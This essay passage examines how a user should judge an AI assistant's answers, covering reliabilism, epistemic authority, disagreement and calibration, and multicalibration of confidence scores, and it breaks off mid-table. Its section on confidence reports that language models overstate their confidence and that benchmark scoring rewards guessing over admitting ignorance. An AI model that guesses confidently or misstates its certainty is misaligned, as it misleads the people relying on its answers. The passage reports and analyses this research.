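Suppose, with invented numbers, that the woman's father is 70 and his kidneys work at 30% of normal. The assistant has answered questions about another 70-year-old, with kidneys at 60%, and about a 40-year-old, with kidneys at 30%. If the typical deviation in the general public is 15 years for age and 20 points for kidney function, the other 70-year-old is at a distance of 30/20, or 1.5, and the 40-year-old is at 30/15, or 2. The other 70-year-old is then the more similar case. But if the typical deviation in kidney function among kidney patients is only 10 points, using that figure raises the other 70-year-old's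 distance to 3 and makes the 40-year-old the more similar case. So anyone using the formula to find a reference class first has to choose a reference population.

Written questions are harder to compare than ages. Changing "kidney" to "knee" alters one word and may change the right dose, while a doctor could rewrite the woman's whole question without changing the dose. A measure of similarity based on medical content would therefore group her version with the doctor's. But in the developer's test, the assistant got 91% of the professionally worded dose questions right and 75% of the lay-worded ones. One could adjust the measure to separate them, but Buijsman holds that the range must not depend on where the system is right. His proposal needs some such rule to avoid the same problem as Beebe's, but even with it, a range of "similar" questions can still mix ones the assistant answers well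 with ones it answers badly.

Lyons objects to local measures in general. Suppose someone adds whenever he should multiply. Among positive whole numbers, he gets only 2 × 2 right, and nobody would call his belief that 2 × 2 = 4 justified. Yet his method is 100% reliable over a range that contains only this problem. Buijsman answers that the range must have a reasonable size. This requirement handles the example, because the method gets only one of the 25 products of two whole numbers from 1 to 5 right.

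The answer is less helpful when the errors are further away. Suppose the assistant always names the standard adult dose, which is right for healthy kidneys and wrong for badly damaged ones. A small range of cases around the father's then contains only errors, while a large one contains mostly right answers. Buijsman wants ranges that are "reasonably large, but not too large", and he chooses the size by checking which verdicts it gives in familiar examples. This is close to the case-by-case choice that Conee and Feldman ruled out.

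The restriction on content has a different weakness. When software labels a face "woman", Buijsman would count every similar face it labels "woman", plus the women it mislabels as men. Suppose the software has this record on 200 similar faces (again with invented numbers).

| | Labelled "woman" | Labelled "man" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 women | 65 | 35 |
| 100 men | 10 | 90 |

Buijsman's range contains 110 faces, and the software labels 65 of them (59%) correctly. Of the 75 faces it labels "woman", 65 (87%) are women. The 59% is relevant to how well the software recognises women. But someone who wants to know whether a particular "woman" label is right needs the 87%, because the women whom the software labelled as men are not cases like the one she is judging.

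Goldman had considered a restriction that would instead favor broader processes. He imagined someone who believes whatever the Pope asserts. If the Pope were infallible, this process would be perfectly reliable, but Goldman thought the beliefs would still not be justified. He therefore suggested that the relevant processes might have to be neutral about content, so that "believing the Pope" would not count as a process of its own. By the same reasoning, "believing the assistant" would not count either. The woman's belief would fall under something as broad as believing what one is told, and neither the 93% nor the 75% would be the relevant rate.

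### Users who cannot tell

Suppose two women ask the assistant the same question in the same words. One woman's father has healthy kidneys and the other's has damaged ones, but neither woman knows this. The assistant is right 95% of the time in cases like the first and 60% of the time in cases like the second. If justification depends on reliability near the case, the first woman's belief may well be justified and the second woman's is not, although they have the same information.

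Goldman would accept this. He denied that people can always find out whether their beliefs are justified. Someone who has forgotten the good evidence for a belief can still be justified in holding it, even if she cannot defend it.

Buijsman also accepts that local unreliability can leave a generally reliable person without justification. In his example, Athena, an experienced and generally reliable judge of barns, is unknowingly travelling through a region full of fake ones, where she is unreliable. If the region is large and varied enough to fill the range of similar cases, Buijsman concludes that she is not justified in believing that she sees a barn. He adds that nobody could blame her for believing it, and that doing so may be her only rational option.

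This is a defensible use of the word "justified", because it identifies which of the two daughters has a trustworthy source for her case. But the daughters have the same information and cannot detect this difference, so it gives neither of them a reason to be more or less confident in the dose than the other. Local reliability may decide whether their trust is justified in Goldman's sense, but they can use it to set their confidence only as far as they have evidence about it.

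### Authority within a domain

Theories of epistemic authority put more weight on what the user can recognise. Lange starts from Christoph Jäger's definition, on which a source is an authority only for a particular person, in a particular domain and at a particular time. The source must be in a much better position than that person to reach the truth in that domain, and the person must correctly believe that it can help her.

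Some philosophers argue that people who consult an authority that is right more often than they are should set aside their own reasons, because mixing in their own judgement risks making them less accurate. This argument, too, depends on which questions are used to measure reliability. Suppose a nurse answers 85% of medical questions correctly and an AI assistant answers 93% correctly, but on doses for kidney patients the nurse is right 90% of the time and the assistant 75%. Judging by the figures for medicine as a whole, the nurse should set her own judgement aside, but doing so on doses for kidney patients would make her less accurate.

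Lange instead holds that the user should add the system's answer to her own reasons, a view he calls "total evidence" deference. She defers by default, but withholds or reconsiders deference if the claim lies outside the system's validated domain, there are signs of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or she has reasons that the system has probably not taken into account.

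Lange gives no rule for drawing the boundary of the domain, and the woman's case shows why one is needed. Her question is inside the domain if the developer's test validates the assistant for medicine or for doses. But if the domain is lay-worded dose questions about kidney disease, the test has only ten relevant questions, which is hardly a validation. These possible domains are the same reference classes she had to choose from at the start.

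The condition on recurring errors allows one to exclude areas where the system keeps failing, but it does not settle the matter, because whether errors look like a pattern depends on how one groups the questions. The 50 errors on lay-worded dose questions are a quarter of the answers in that class but half a percent of the answers in the whole test.

A boundary is also a crude way to set a credence. Lange expects few current systems to meet his requirements for authority. Narrow medical imaging software with rigorous clinical validation comes closest. On a strict reading, then, the woman should not defer to a general-purpose assistant. But a source that is right 75% of the time on questions like hers still gives her some reason to believe the dose. An answer to a question just outside a validated domain should usually get a somewhat lower credence than an answer to one just inside it, but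 Lange's conditions do not determine how much lower.

### When one error matters more than the rate

In 2018, the philosophers of science Juan Durán and Nico Formanek introduced "computational reliabilism", a version of reliabilism for computer systems too complex for anyone to check step by step (Schmidt and Blatt 2026, *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*). On this view, a belief based on a system's results is justified if the computational process is reliable. Unlike Goldman, Durán and Formanek also ask for reasons to think the process is reliable. These can come from formal checks of the software, tests of how well it works under changed conditions, its past successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

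Such reasons can sometimes reveal a boundary that test results alone would not. Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025) gives the example of face recognition software that measures the distances between the eyes, nose, mouth and jaw. Anyone who knows this can predict that surgical masks will cause trouble, without first testing the software on people in masks. Durán recommends suspending trust in the software until people stop wearing masks or the developers adapt the method. This is similar to Lange's condition on domains, except that the boundary comes from knowledge of the method. Nobody understands in comparable detail how a large language model arrives at a dose.

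Durán was responding to the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who objects to any theory that relies on success rates alone. Humphreys argues that one grave error can be enough reason to stop regarding a system as reliable, even if it hardly changes the rate. Durán illustrates this with the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch in 1996. Its engineers had reused guidance software that had worked well on Ariane 4, but the new rocket's horizontal velocity was too large for the software to store. Although this failure made little difference to the software's overall success rate, nobody could reasonably have relied on the same software for the next Ariane 5.

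To someone estimating how likely the next answer is to be right, the error's cause matters more than its seriousness, which Humphreys emphasises. Once investigators had found the cause, they could identify a class of flights, those with a higher horizontal velocity, on which the software was likely to fail every time. They would have learned just as much from a harmless error with the same cause, and very little from a disaster caused by a freak event.

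In another of Durán's examples, NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Other people with medicated pets now have reason to doubt their own scores, even if the system is right about nearly everyone else. Likewise, if the woman with the painkiller question reads that the assistant once gave a kidney patient the standard dose because it did not account for his kidney disease, that report should affect her credence more than the 93% does.

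Durán defends reliabilism by separating random errors from systematic ones. If a grave error is random, he regards it as bad luck and still considers the system reliable. To tell which kind of error it is, he proposes running the system again under similar conditions. If independent runs produce the same error, he considers the chance of bad luck negligible.

This may suit conventional software, in which random faults are rare, but it does not suit chatbots. GPT-5 was wrong about the car wash in three of ten runs, and the question allows only one wrong answer. If its long-run error rate on that prompt is 30%, it will make the same error in both of two independent runs 9% of the time, which is not negligible. The distinction is also less useful here. Each of GPT-5's errors may be random, but a 30% error rate is a stable fact about how it handles that question, and a user should take it into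 account.

Durán's other replies concern errors with a lasting cause. He holds that users should drop a poor sign of reliability when a better one is available. For example, two researchers claimed about 95% accuracy for a network that identified criminals from photographs of their faces. Durán argues that this figure is the wrong kind of support, because nothing in the network reflected what is known about the causes of crime. For causes of error that nobody has thought of, such as the pet prescriptions, he relies on debate and scrutiny by the people who use and study a system. This is reasonable, but it usually helps people who use the system after someone has been harmed.

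### The user as part of the process

Schmidt and Blatt object that computational reliabilism leaves out the person who forms the belief. They describe a rescue robot whose radiation map shows only radiation from solid objects. A police officer who knows this will not conclude from a clear map that a contaminated laboratory is safe, but an officer who does not know it might. Only the first officer forms beliefs reliably, though both use the same map. Cases can therefore be sorted by what the user knows, as well as by subject and wording. This knowledge affects whether the user's belief is true, which is not quite the same as whether the system's output is correct.

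They also argue that the more is at stake, the more reliable a process must be to count as reliable. Your memory that your bank is open on Saturdays may be good enough when a mistake would cost you a small fine, but not when it would be disastrous. The stakes affect how the woman should use her credence, not what it should be. The risk of the painkiller harming her father does not make the assistant less likely to be right about the dose, but it may mean that a credence of 0.75, or even 0.93, is too low to act on without asking a pharmacist.

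Since most users cannot assess a system themselves, Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it. Developers would have to describe to the certifiers the system's main components, its design choices and the problems they expect. The certifiers would still have to decide which kinds of cases to test separately, but they would have far more evidence than a user has, and they could publish the limits of what they had tested. A certificate that covered only "adults with healthy kidneys" would be more useful to the woman than the 93% figure, if she knew whether her father's kidneys were healthy.

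## What changes once the AI has answered and the user disagrees?

Most of the reference classes so far have been classes of questions, and a user could in principle place her question in one before asking it. Once the assistant replies, she also learns what the answer is and whether it agrees with what she already thought. Each fact puts her question in a new reference class. An assistant that is right 95% of the time overall may be right much less often when a user disagrees with it, or when it gives one particular answer.

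### Reliability given a disagreement

Philosophers have mostly discussed disagreement between people who have looked at the same evidence. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that your confidence in such cases should depend on how likely you thought it, before working through the issue, that you would be right if the two of you disagreed in circumstances like these, rather than on the other person's general track record. Suppose you and a friend are equally good judges in general, but she reasons badly in hot weather and you don't. If you expected her to be mistaken in 80% of your hot-weather disagreements, you should be 80% confident that she is mistaken when you disagree on a hot day.

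Elga calls this the equal weight view, because if you expect someone to be right in half of your disagreements, their opinion deserves as much weight as yours. Despite the name, the view also covers advisers who are better or worse judges than you. The same adviser can be as reliable as you on arithmetic but less reliable on euthanasia.

In Elga's example, you and a friend get different answers to a multiplication problem. The circumstances can include how much scratch paper you each had, how much coffee you drank, how confident you each were, and whether the problem involves carrying many 1s, in case one of you tends to forget to carry. They can't include the steps of your own calculation, because you could then cite those steps as proof that your friend is wrong, and her disagreement would never count as evidence against you. This limits how narrow the reference class may be, but many classes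 remain, and Elga gives no rule for choosing among them. He also leaves aside how to rate an adviser, which he calls a "huge, difficult, and domain-specific matter".

Elga's main argument concerns people who simply back themselves. If you and a friend judged a long series of horse races without ever learning who won, and you were 70% confident of being right in every disagreement, you would end up almost certain that you had the better record. Elga finds this absurd, because comparing your judgments doesn't show which of you was right. Users can make the same mistake with an AI. A user will underestimate the AI's accuracy if she counts every disagreement as its error, and will conclude that it is never wrong if she counts every disagreement as her own. To learn how often the AI is right when they disagree, she has to settle some of the disagreements another way, such as by looking up the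 answers.

If you and a friend split a modest restaurant bill, and you get $28 while she gets $280, you should favour your own answer. Elga's rule allows this because, before doing the sum, you would already have expected that when a friend's answer strikes you as insane, she has probably made the mistake. The woman asking about painkillers might likewise find the assistant's answer absurd if it named ten times the dose on the packet. How far this should lower her credence in that answer depends on how often answers that strike her as absurd turn out to be wrong, and the experiments described earlier give little reason to assume that people are good at spotting an AI's errors.

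The rule applies to people who have the same evidence. If an adviser lacks something you know, Elga recommends believing what she would believe if she knew it too. In his example, a weather forecaster doesn't know that you have been secretly seeding the clouds, so you should adopt the probability of rain she would give if you told her. You can easily give a chatbot the missing information. If the woman doubts the dose because of her father's kidney disease, which she never mentioned, she should tell the assistant about it and ask again before weighing its judgement against her own.

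### A worked example

Suppose a junior doctor puts yes-or-no questions about drug safety to an assistant, and writes down her own answer before reading its reply. (All the numbers are invented.) The assistant is right 95% of the time overall. It is weak on a tenth of the questions, those whose answer depends on how well the patient's kidneys work. It gets 60% of these right and 98.9% of the others. The doctor doesn't always recognise a kidney question, but she is right 80% of the time on both kinds. Within each kind, her errors and the assistant's are independent, so knowing whether one of them is right says nothing about the other. Over 10,000 questions, the expected results are:

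| | Kidney questions | Other questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 480 | 7,121 | 7,601 |
| Only the assistant right | 120 | 1,780 | 1,900 |
| Only the doctor right | 320 | 79 | 399 |
| Both wrong | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Assistant right when they disagree | 27% | 96% | 83% |

The doctor and the assistant disagree on 2,299 questions, and the assistant is right on 1,900 of them. When the doctor sees that the assistant disagrees with her, her credence in its answer should fall from 0.95 to about 0.83. The probability that her question is about kidneys rises from 10% to 19%, because 440 of the disagreements are on kidney questions.

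For any group of yes-or-no questions on which the errors are independent, let a be the AI's accuracy and u the user's. Then

$$P(\text{AI right} \mid \text{disagreement}) = \frac{a(1-u)}{a(1-u) + (1-a)u}$$

The numerator is the share of questions that only the AI gets right, and the denominator adds the share that only the user gets right. With overall accuracies of 0.95 for the AI and 0.80 for the doctor, the result is 0.19/0.23, or 83%, so the doctor could have calculated it without knowing about the weak tenth. This shortcut works only because she is equally accurate on both kinds of question.

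The 83% is an average of two very different rates. If she can't tell what kind of question she has, she should side with the assistant. If she recognises a kidney question, she should keep her own answer, because the assistant is right in only 27% of those disagreements. Doing so would reduce her errors from about 500 in 10,000, if she accepted all the assistant's answers, to about 300.

A kidney specialist who gets 95% of the kidney questions right has a stronger reason to overrule the assistant. When they disagree on a kidney question, the assistant is right only about 7% of the time, although its accuracy on all the kidney questions is still 60%.

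Agreement is informative too, and Elga gives a more general version of his rule that covers it. When the junior doctor and the assistant give the same answer, that answer is right about 99% of the time. On kidney questions, a shared answer is right 86% of the time, compared with 60% for the assistant's answers alone.

### When the errors are related

A doctor and an AI may well make the same mistakes. She may have learned from a textbook whose errors were also in its training data, or a badly worded question may mislead them both. Suppose each is as accurate as before, but they are both wrong on 200 of the 10,000 questions instead of 100, and 140 of these 200 are kidney questions. The AI is then right in 86% of all disagreements, up from 83%, but in 19% of disagreements on kidney questions, down from 27%.

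Both changes favour whoever is more accurate on the questions concerned. If the doctor and the assistant make more errors together, each has fewer left to make alone, and the more accurate one had fewer to begin with. Agreement also becomes weaker evidence, because the answers they share are now right 97.5% of the time, compared with 98.7% when their errors were independent. If the two instead tended to err on different questions, all of these figures would move the other way.

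Independence matters even more when a user collects several opinions. Elga accepts that if 99 people you consider your equals at arithmetic, working separately, all get a different answer from yours, you should become extremely confident that they are right. Agreement among 99 runs of one assistant is much weaker evidence, since every run can repeat the same mistake, as GPT-5.1 did in its ten wrong answers about the car wash.

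Many real questions have more than two possible answers, so both sides of a disagreement can be wrong. If errors were again independent, and the doctor and the assistant never chose the same wrong answer, the 80 kidney questions that both got wrong would also be disagreements. The assistant would then be right in 23% of the kidney disagreements, the doctor in 62%, and neither in 15%. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, both sides were wrong on more than a quarter of the questions where participants changed the model's answer.

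### What the answer says

The content of an answer can matter even more than disagreement. Take software that checks scans for a disease that 1% of patients have. It gives the right verdict for 90% of the patients who have the disease and for 90% of those who don't, so its overall accuracy is 90%. Among 10,000 patients, 100 have the disease and the software flags 90 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 who are healthy. Of its 1,080 positive verdicts, only about 8% are right:

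$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.99} \approx 0.083$$

A negative verdict, in contrast, is right 99.9% of the time. Before a patient hears her result, 0.9 is a reasonable credence that it will be correct. Afterwards, 0.9 is wrong for every patient, because it averages over the two verdicts and each patient now knows which one she received. Someone who still gives a positive verdict a credence of 0.9 commits the base-rate fallacy by ignoring how common the condition is.

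The relevant reference class is the set of cases in which the software gave this verdict. (Buijsman's restriction by content gives nearly the same class here, but also includes the ten sick patients whom the software missed.) The same problem arises when a chatbot suggests a rare disease as the cause of a common symptom. The user can't infer from a high score on a general medical test how often the chatbot is right when it names that disease.

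### Calibrationism and Isaacs's objection

The base-rate fallacy is also central to a dispute about how people should respond to doubts about their own reasoning. Schoenfield (2015), in *A Dilemma for Calibrationism*, describes a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Ground control then warns her that she is at great risk of hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs reasoning, and that pilots at her altitude get such calculations right only 50% of the time. Calibrationists say that her credence that she has enough fuel should now be 0.5, or 0.6 if the figure were 60%.

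Schoenfield breaks the view into two principles. The first is that your credence in your judgement should equal your expected reliability on the question. The second is that you must estimate this reliability independently of the reasoning in doubt. Without the second principle, the pilot could argue that her calculation shows she has enough fuel, and that since this is what she concluded, she must be one of the pilots who got it right.

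White (2009), in *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers*, asks whether we should treat our own beliefs as we treat other people's, as more or less reliable indicators of the facts. According to Sliwa and Horowitz, in *Respecting All The Evidence*, he formulated such a rule but did not defend it. Schoenfield lists Elga, David Christensen, and Sliwa and Horowitz among those who have defended versions of calibrationism. Ye (2022), in *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism*, later defended a new version meant to avoid the difficulties of the traditional one.

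These philosophers discuss a person's confidence in her own conclusions, but simple deference applies the same rule to a machine. An objection to the rule therefore also applies to using a published accuracy figure this way.

Isaacs (2021) argues in *The Fallacy of Calibrationism* that calibrationism, though intuitive, cannot be correct because it relies on the base-rate fallacy. For example, the scan software has an expected reliability of 90%, so a simple calibrationist would give a positive verdict a credence of 0.9, which is more than 80 percentage points too high.

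The best reply is that the rule should use a different reliability figure. Sliwa and Horowitz explain the reasoning behind White's rule by saying that once you have seen the outcome of a process, your credence in it should equal the reliability you expected of the process given that outcome. That reliability is 8% for a positive scan, so a calibrationist who takes the verdict into account avoids the fallacy. The general version of Elga's rule also avoids it, because it uses the prior probability of the disputed claim itself, conditional on how each side evaluated it.

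This answers the example but makes the rule much harder to use. A hospital could look up the software's 90%, whereas the 8% also depends on who is being scanned. At a clinic where half of the patients have the disease, a positive verdict from the same software would be right 90% of the time. The user therefore needs to know how probable the answer was before the software gave it, and no accuracy test of the software measures that.

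She could also make the opposite mistake and correct for rarity twice. Suppose a developer reports that 90% of the software's *positive verdicts* proved right in a population where 1% had the disease. That figure already reflects how rare the disease is, so lowering it for rarity would be wrong. If the label reads only "90% accurate", she can't tell which kind of figure she has.

Another objection to calibrationism concerns what a person does with her evidence. Sliwa and Horowitz imagine Anton, an anaesthetist who correctly concludes that his patient needs dose B. A cook then tells him that he has eaten mushrooms that reduce doctors' accuracy at this task to 60%. His colleague Anna gets the same evidence and the same warning, but she has wrongly concluded that dose A is right. White's rule would give each of them a credence of 0.6 in their own conclusion and treat both as fully rational.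 Schoenfield argues that this makes it too easy to be rational.

Sliwa and Horowitz's own version attaches the 0.6 to whichever dose the evidence really supports, so Anna should favour dose B. Schoenfield objects that such a rule is poorly motivated. It also doesn't much help a layperson who relies on an AI because she can't interpret the medical evidence. She can attach the reliability figure only to the answer she received.

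### The user's own reference class

A user who disagrees with an AI has to estimate how often she herself is right on questions like this one. If the assistant gets 60% of the kidney questions right, its chance of being right in a disagreement depends heavily on her accuracy:

| User's accuracy on kidney questions | Assistant right when they disagree |
|---|---|
| 95% | 7% |
| 80% | 27% |
| 60% | 50% |
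| 50% | 60% |

In the last row she does no better than a coin toss, so her disagreement tells her nothing about the assistant's answer.

The junior doctor's accuracy depends on the reference class, just as the assistant's does. Her 80% might come from an exam, from all the patients she has treated, or from a month of night shifts. Roush (2017), in *Bayesian Re-Calibration*, extends a method for correcting a person's degree of belief in a claim by her reliability on similar claims, and applies it to hypoxia and to disagreement between equals. To use it, someone has to decide which claims are similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Self-Doubt* point out that the estimate is for a particular person, claim and occasion, since reliability also varies with the method the person uses. The doctor is probably right more often when she has checked the patient's blood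 tests than when she answers from memory.

Even the pilot has a reference class problem. Ground control gives her the 50% rate for pilots at her altitude, but she may also belong to a smaller class of pilots trained for thin air, whose rate may be different.

Records are scarcer for people than for AI systems. Developers test an assistant on thousands of questions, but few doctors have taken a comparable test. To measure the 27% directly, to within ten percentage points, the junior doctor would need about 76 disagreements on kidney questions whose right answers she had found out. At the rates in the example, she would have to ask the assistant roughly 1,700 questions to get that many, and then recognise which of them were kidney questions.

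On some subjects the user could not settle the disagreements at all. Elga describes Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and most of the issues connected with it. Ann considers Beth unreliable on abortion because she thinks Beth is wrong about the connected issues. Elga argues that if Ann sets aside those issues as well as abortion itself, there is no fact about how reliable she considers Beth. Ann couldn't fall back on Beth's skill at mathematics, because she has also set aside her views about which skills make someone good at ethics. A user who rates an AI's answers on politics by how well they fit her own views is in a similar position, and she can't use its record on drug doses to work out which of them is right.

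The woman asking about painkillers has no opinion on the dose, so her own accuracy hardly matters. But if she calls a pharmacist who names a different dose, she needs to know how often the pharmacist and the assistant are each right about painkillers for kidney patients, and she has no good figure for either.

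## Can a confidence score be made accurate within each kind of question?

An AI system can attach a confidence score to each answer. If the assistant scored its answer about the painkiller dose at 75%, and 75% of the answers with that score were right, the woman could use the score as her credence without having to find a reference class herself. Scores are fairly easy to make accurate on average over all questions, but harder to make accurate within every kind of question that matters, including dose questions and lay-worded questions.

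Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system answers 500 questions about capital cities and 500 requests for academic citations, and gives every answer a confidence score of 80%. It gets 490 of the capitals right (98%) and 310 of the citations (62%). That is 800 right answers out of 1,000, so the scores are perfectly calibrated overall, yet they are 18 points too low for capitals and 18 points too high for citations. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024), the source of this pairing of topics, points out that even perfect calibration allows such errors because it averages over both kinds of question.

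### How accurate is the confidence that models state?

The simplest way to get a score is to ask the model for one. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) did this with 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models' confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. The direction of the error depended on the kind of question. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance test, where they got only 58.6% right. On science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

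Michael and colleagues varied difficulty without changing the subject by asking the models to guess how long a person of a given sex and age would live, and how likely the guess was to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real probabilities came from US life tables. For the one-year range, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the real probability was 9.6%. On easier versions, they tended to be underconfident. This pattern arises whenever confidence changes less than accuracy does as questions get harder, and it means that an answer with a given confidence score is less likely to be right on a hard question than on an easy one. Models trained to reason at length were much better calibrated on this task than ordinary chat models.

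ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions of four kinds. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling exact words from books. It was slightly underconfident on questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds. There were only 50 questions of each kind, so the sizes of these gaps are uncertain, but no single correction would suit both models.

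*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90 and 100, averaging about 98, but was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 spread its scores more widely and was closer to calibrated. Lowering Sol's scores to around 82 would fix the average, but they vary so little that the user would learn little more from them than the model's overall accuracy.

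### Why training rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, offer an explanation for confident errors. Models first learn from a huge collection of text, and some facts in it, such as birthdays, can't be worked out from any pattern. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the share of such facts a model gets wrong after this stage will be at least the share that appeared only once in the text. If 20% of birthdays appeared only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models seldom make mistakes about facts that many documents repeat. This would explain a gap like the one between capitals and citations, since far more documents name the capital of France than cite a typical theorem.

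Later training could teach models to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage it. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a small chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. Developers who tune their models to do well on these tests will end up with models that guess.

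Kalai and colleagues propose that each test state a confidence target t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then beats declining when

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

which is true exactly when p is greater than t. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points, so an answer with a 75% chance of being right would lose 1.5 points on average.

This explains why models answer when they should decline, but it only partly explains why their stated confidence is wrong. An ordinary accuracy test ignores stated confidence, so it doesn't reward developers for getting it right. There is also evidence that later training can damage calibration. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. *Position* (2026), a paper on making models more self-consistent, cites newer research with similar results.

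### Calibration within overlapping groups

A developer can also correct the scores afterwards, without changing the model. To make them accurate within each kind of question, the developer needs multicalibration, which requires calibration within every group on a list. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as a protection against discrimination. The paper's example is a lender that gives everyone in a disadvantaged community the community's average chance of repaying a loan. These predictions are calibrated for the community as a whole but too low for its creditworthy members. With multicalibration, the list can include those members as well as the whole community.

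Detommaso and colleagues applied the idea to language models. Let x be a question together with the model's answer, let Y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let f(x) be the confidence score. A group function g(x) is 1 if x belongs to a certain group and 0 if it doesn't. One x can belong to several groups, such as "about mathematics" and "at school level". The error in group g at score p is the observed success rate minus the score:

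$$\Delta_{p,g} = P\big(Y=1 \mid f(x)=p,\ g(x)=1\big) - p$$

The group's calibration error is the average of the squared errors over all the scores in the group:

$$E(g) = \sum_p P\big(f(x)=p \mid g(x)=1\big)\,\Delta_{p,g}^2$$

The scores are multicalibrated to within a tolerance α if every group on the list satisfies

$$P\big(g(x)=1\big)\cdot E(g) < \alpha$$

In the example with capitals and citations, each group's calibration error is 0.18², or 0.0324. Each group contains half of the questions, so the left-hand side is 0.0162. The scores would pass with a tolerance of 0.02 and fail with a tolerance of 0.01.

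The definition guarantees less for small groups because it multiplies the error by the group's share of all questions. With the medical assistant's 10,000 test questions and a tolerance of 0.001, the typical error could be at most about 3 points over all questions, but as much as 22 points for the 200 lay-worded dose questions. For the ten kidney questions, there would be no limit.

### The algorithm

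The basic algorithm needs a set of answers that somebody has already marked right or wrong. It works as follows:

1. Round all scores to a fixed set of levels.
2. For each group and score level, compare the score with the observed success rate. Square the difference and multiply it by the share of all questions that have this score and belong to this group.
3. Find the group and level with the largest result, and replace the score there with the observed rate, rounded to the nearest level.
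4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every group is within the tolerance.

Apart from small losses through rounding, each correction makes the scores more accurate. If a share u of some set of answers is right and all of them have the score s, their mean squared error is

$$u(1-s)^2 + (1-u)s^2 = (s-u)^2 + u(1-u)$$

Setting s equal to u removes the first term and changes no other answer's score, so the mean squared error over all questions falls by exactly the amount calculated in step 2. In the example with capitals and citations, two corrections lower the error by 0.0162 each, from 0.16 to about 0.128. The error cannot fall below zero, so the corrections must end. Detommaso and colleagues give a limit of 4/α² rounds.

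The medical test shows how the algorithm handles overlapping groups. Suppose the developer lists only three groups (all questions, dose questions and lay-worded questions), starts with a score of 93% for every answer and sets a tolerance of 0.00003. If we ignore rounding, the algorithm makes four corrections.

| Correction | Answers changed | Old score | New score | Fall in mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
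| 1 | 2,000 lay-worded questions | 93% | 80% | 0.00338 |
| 2 | All 8,000 questions still at 93% | 93% | 96.25% | 0.00085 |
| 3 | 800 dose questions at 96.25% | 96.25% | 91.25% | 0.00020 |
| 4 | 200 dose questions at 80% | 80% | 75% | 0.00005 |

The first correction makes the scores accurate for lay-worded questions, but it leaves the scores for all other questions at 93%, when 96.25% of those answers are correct. The algorithm therefore has to keep checking groups whose scores were accurate before.

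The last correction lowers the score on the woman's answer from 80% to 75%, the true rate for lay-worded dose questions. Nobody listed those questions as a group, but by then they are exactly the dose questions with a score of 80%, so the algorithm finds their rate. Reichenbach and Kyburg had no answer when two classes overlapped and nobody had figures for the overlap. The algorithm doesn't solve that problem, because it uses the marked answers to the 200 questions in the overlap. With a looser tolerance of 0.0001, it would have stopped after the third correction and left her answer at 80%.

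If few answers share a group and a score level, the fraction that are correct may be high or low by chance, and using that fraction as the new score makes the scores worse for new questions. Detommaso and colleagues reduce this risk by correcting all scores above or below some level together. They also stop making corrections when the next one would affect too few answers or when correcting no longer improves the scores on a separate set of questions.

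They tested this version on four older language models. For the initial score, they asked each model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities it gave to "True" and "False". On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the typical error of the scores fell from 36 points to 9 in law and from 25 to 8 in medicine. Most of this improvement did not depend on the groups, since a method that adjusted all the scores with a single smooth curve reduced the errors to 10 and 8 points. The version with groups did better in all 16 subject areas, but usually only slightly.

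### Grouping answers by the model's reasoning

Grouping answers helps only if it separates those whose scores are too high from those whose scores are too low, and grouping by topic may not do this. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) added groups based on the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The study used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on four tests. A second model, Gemma4-31B, read each piece of reasoning and answered ten yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it expressed uncertainty, corrected an earlier claim or treated at least two answers as plausible.

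Their clearest example comes from MMLU questions about computer security. After correction by topic, the answers with scores between 70% and 80% had an average score of 76.1%, and 74.7% of them were right, so the scores looked accurate. But when the reasoning had treated several options as plausible, only 17 of 34 answers (50.0%) were right, compared with 48 of the other 53 (90.6%). The average score was about 76% in both groups. The Wilson intervals for the two accuracy rates, 34% to 66% and 80% to 96%, do not overlap. However, Fedorova and colleagues chose this example as an illustration, and most of the other gaps may be smaller.

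The results for whole tests are therefore better evidence. The table gives the Brier score, the mean squared error of the confidence scores on questions not used to correct them, so lower is better. The first row, calculated from Qwen3-8B's accuracy on each test, shows the Brier score a user would get by using that accuracy as the confidence score for every answer.

| Confidence score | MMLU (83% right) | MMLU-Pro (75% right) | TriviaQA (62% right) | PopQA (21% right) |
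|---|---|---|---|---|
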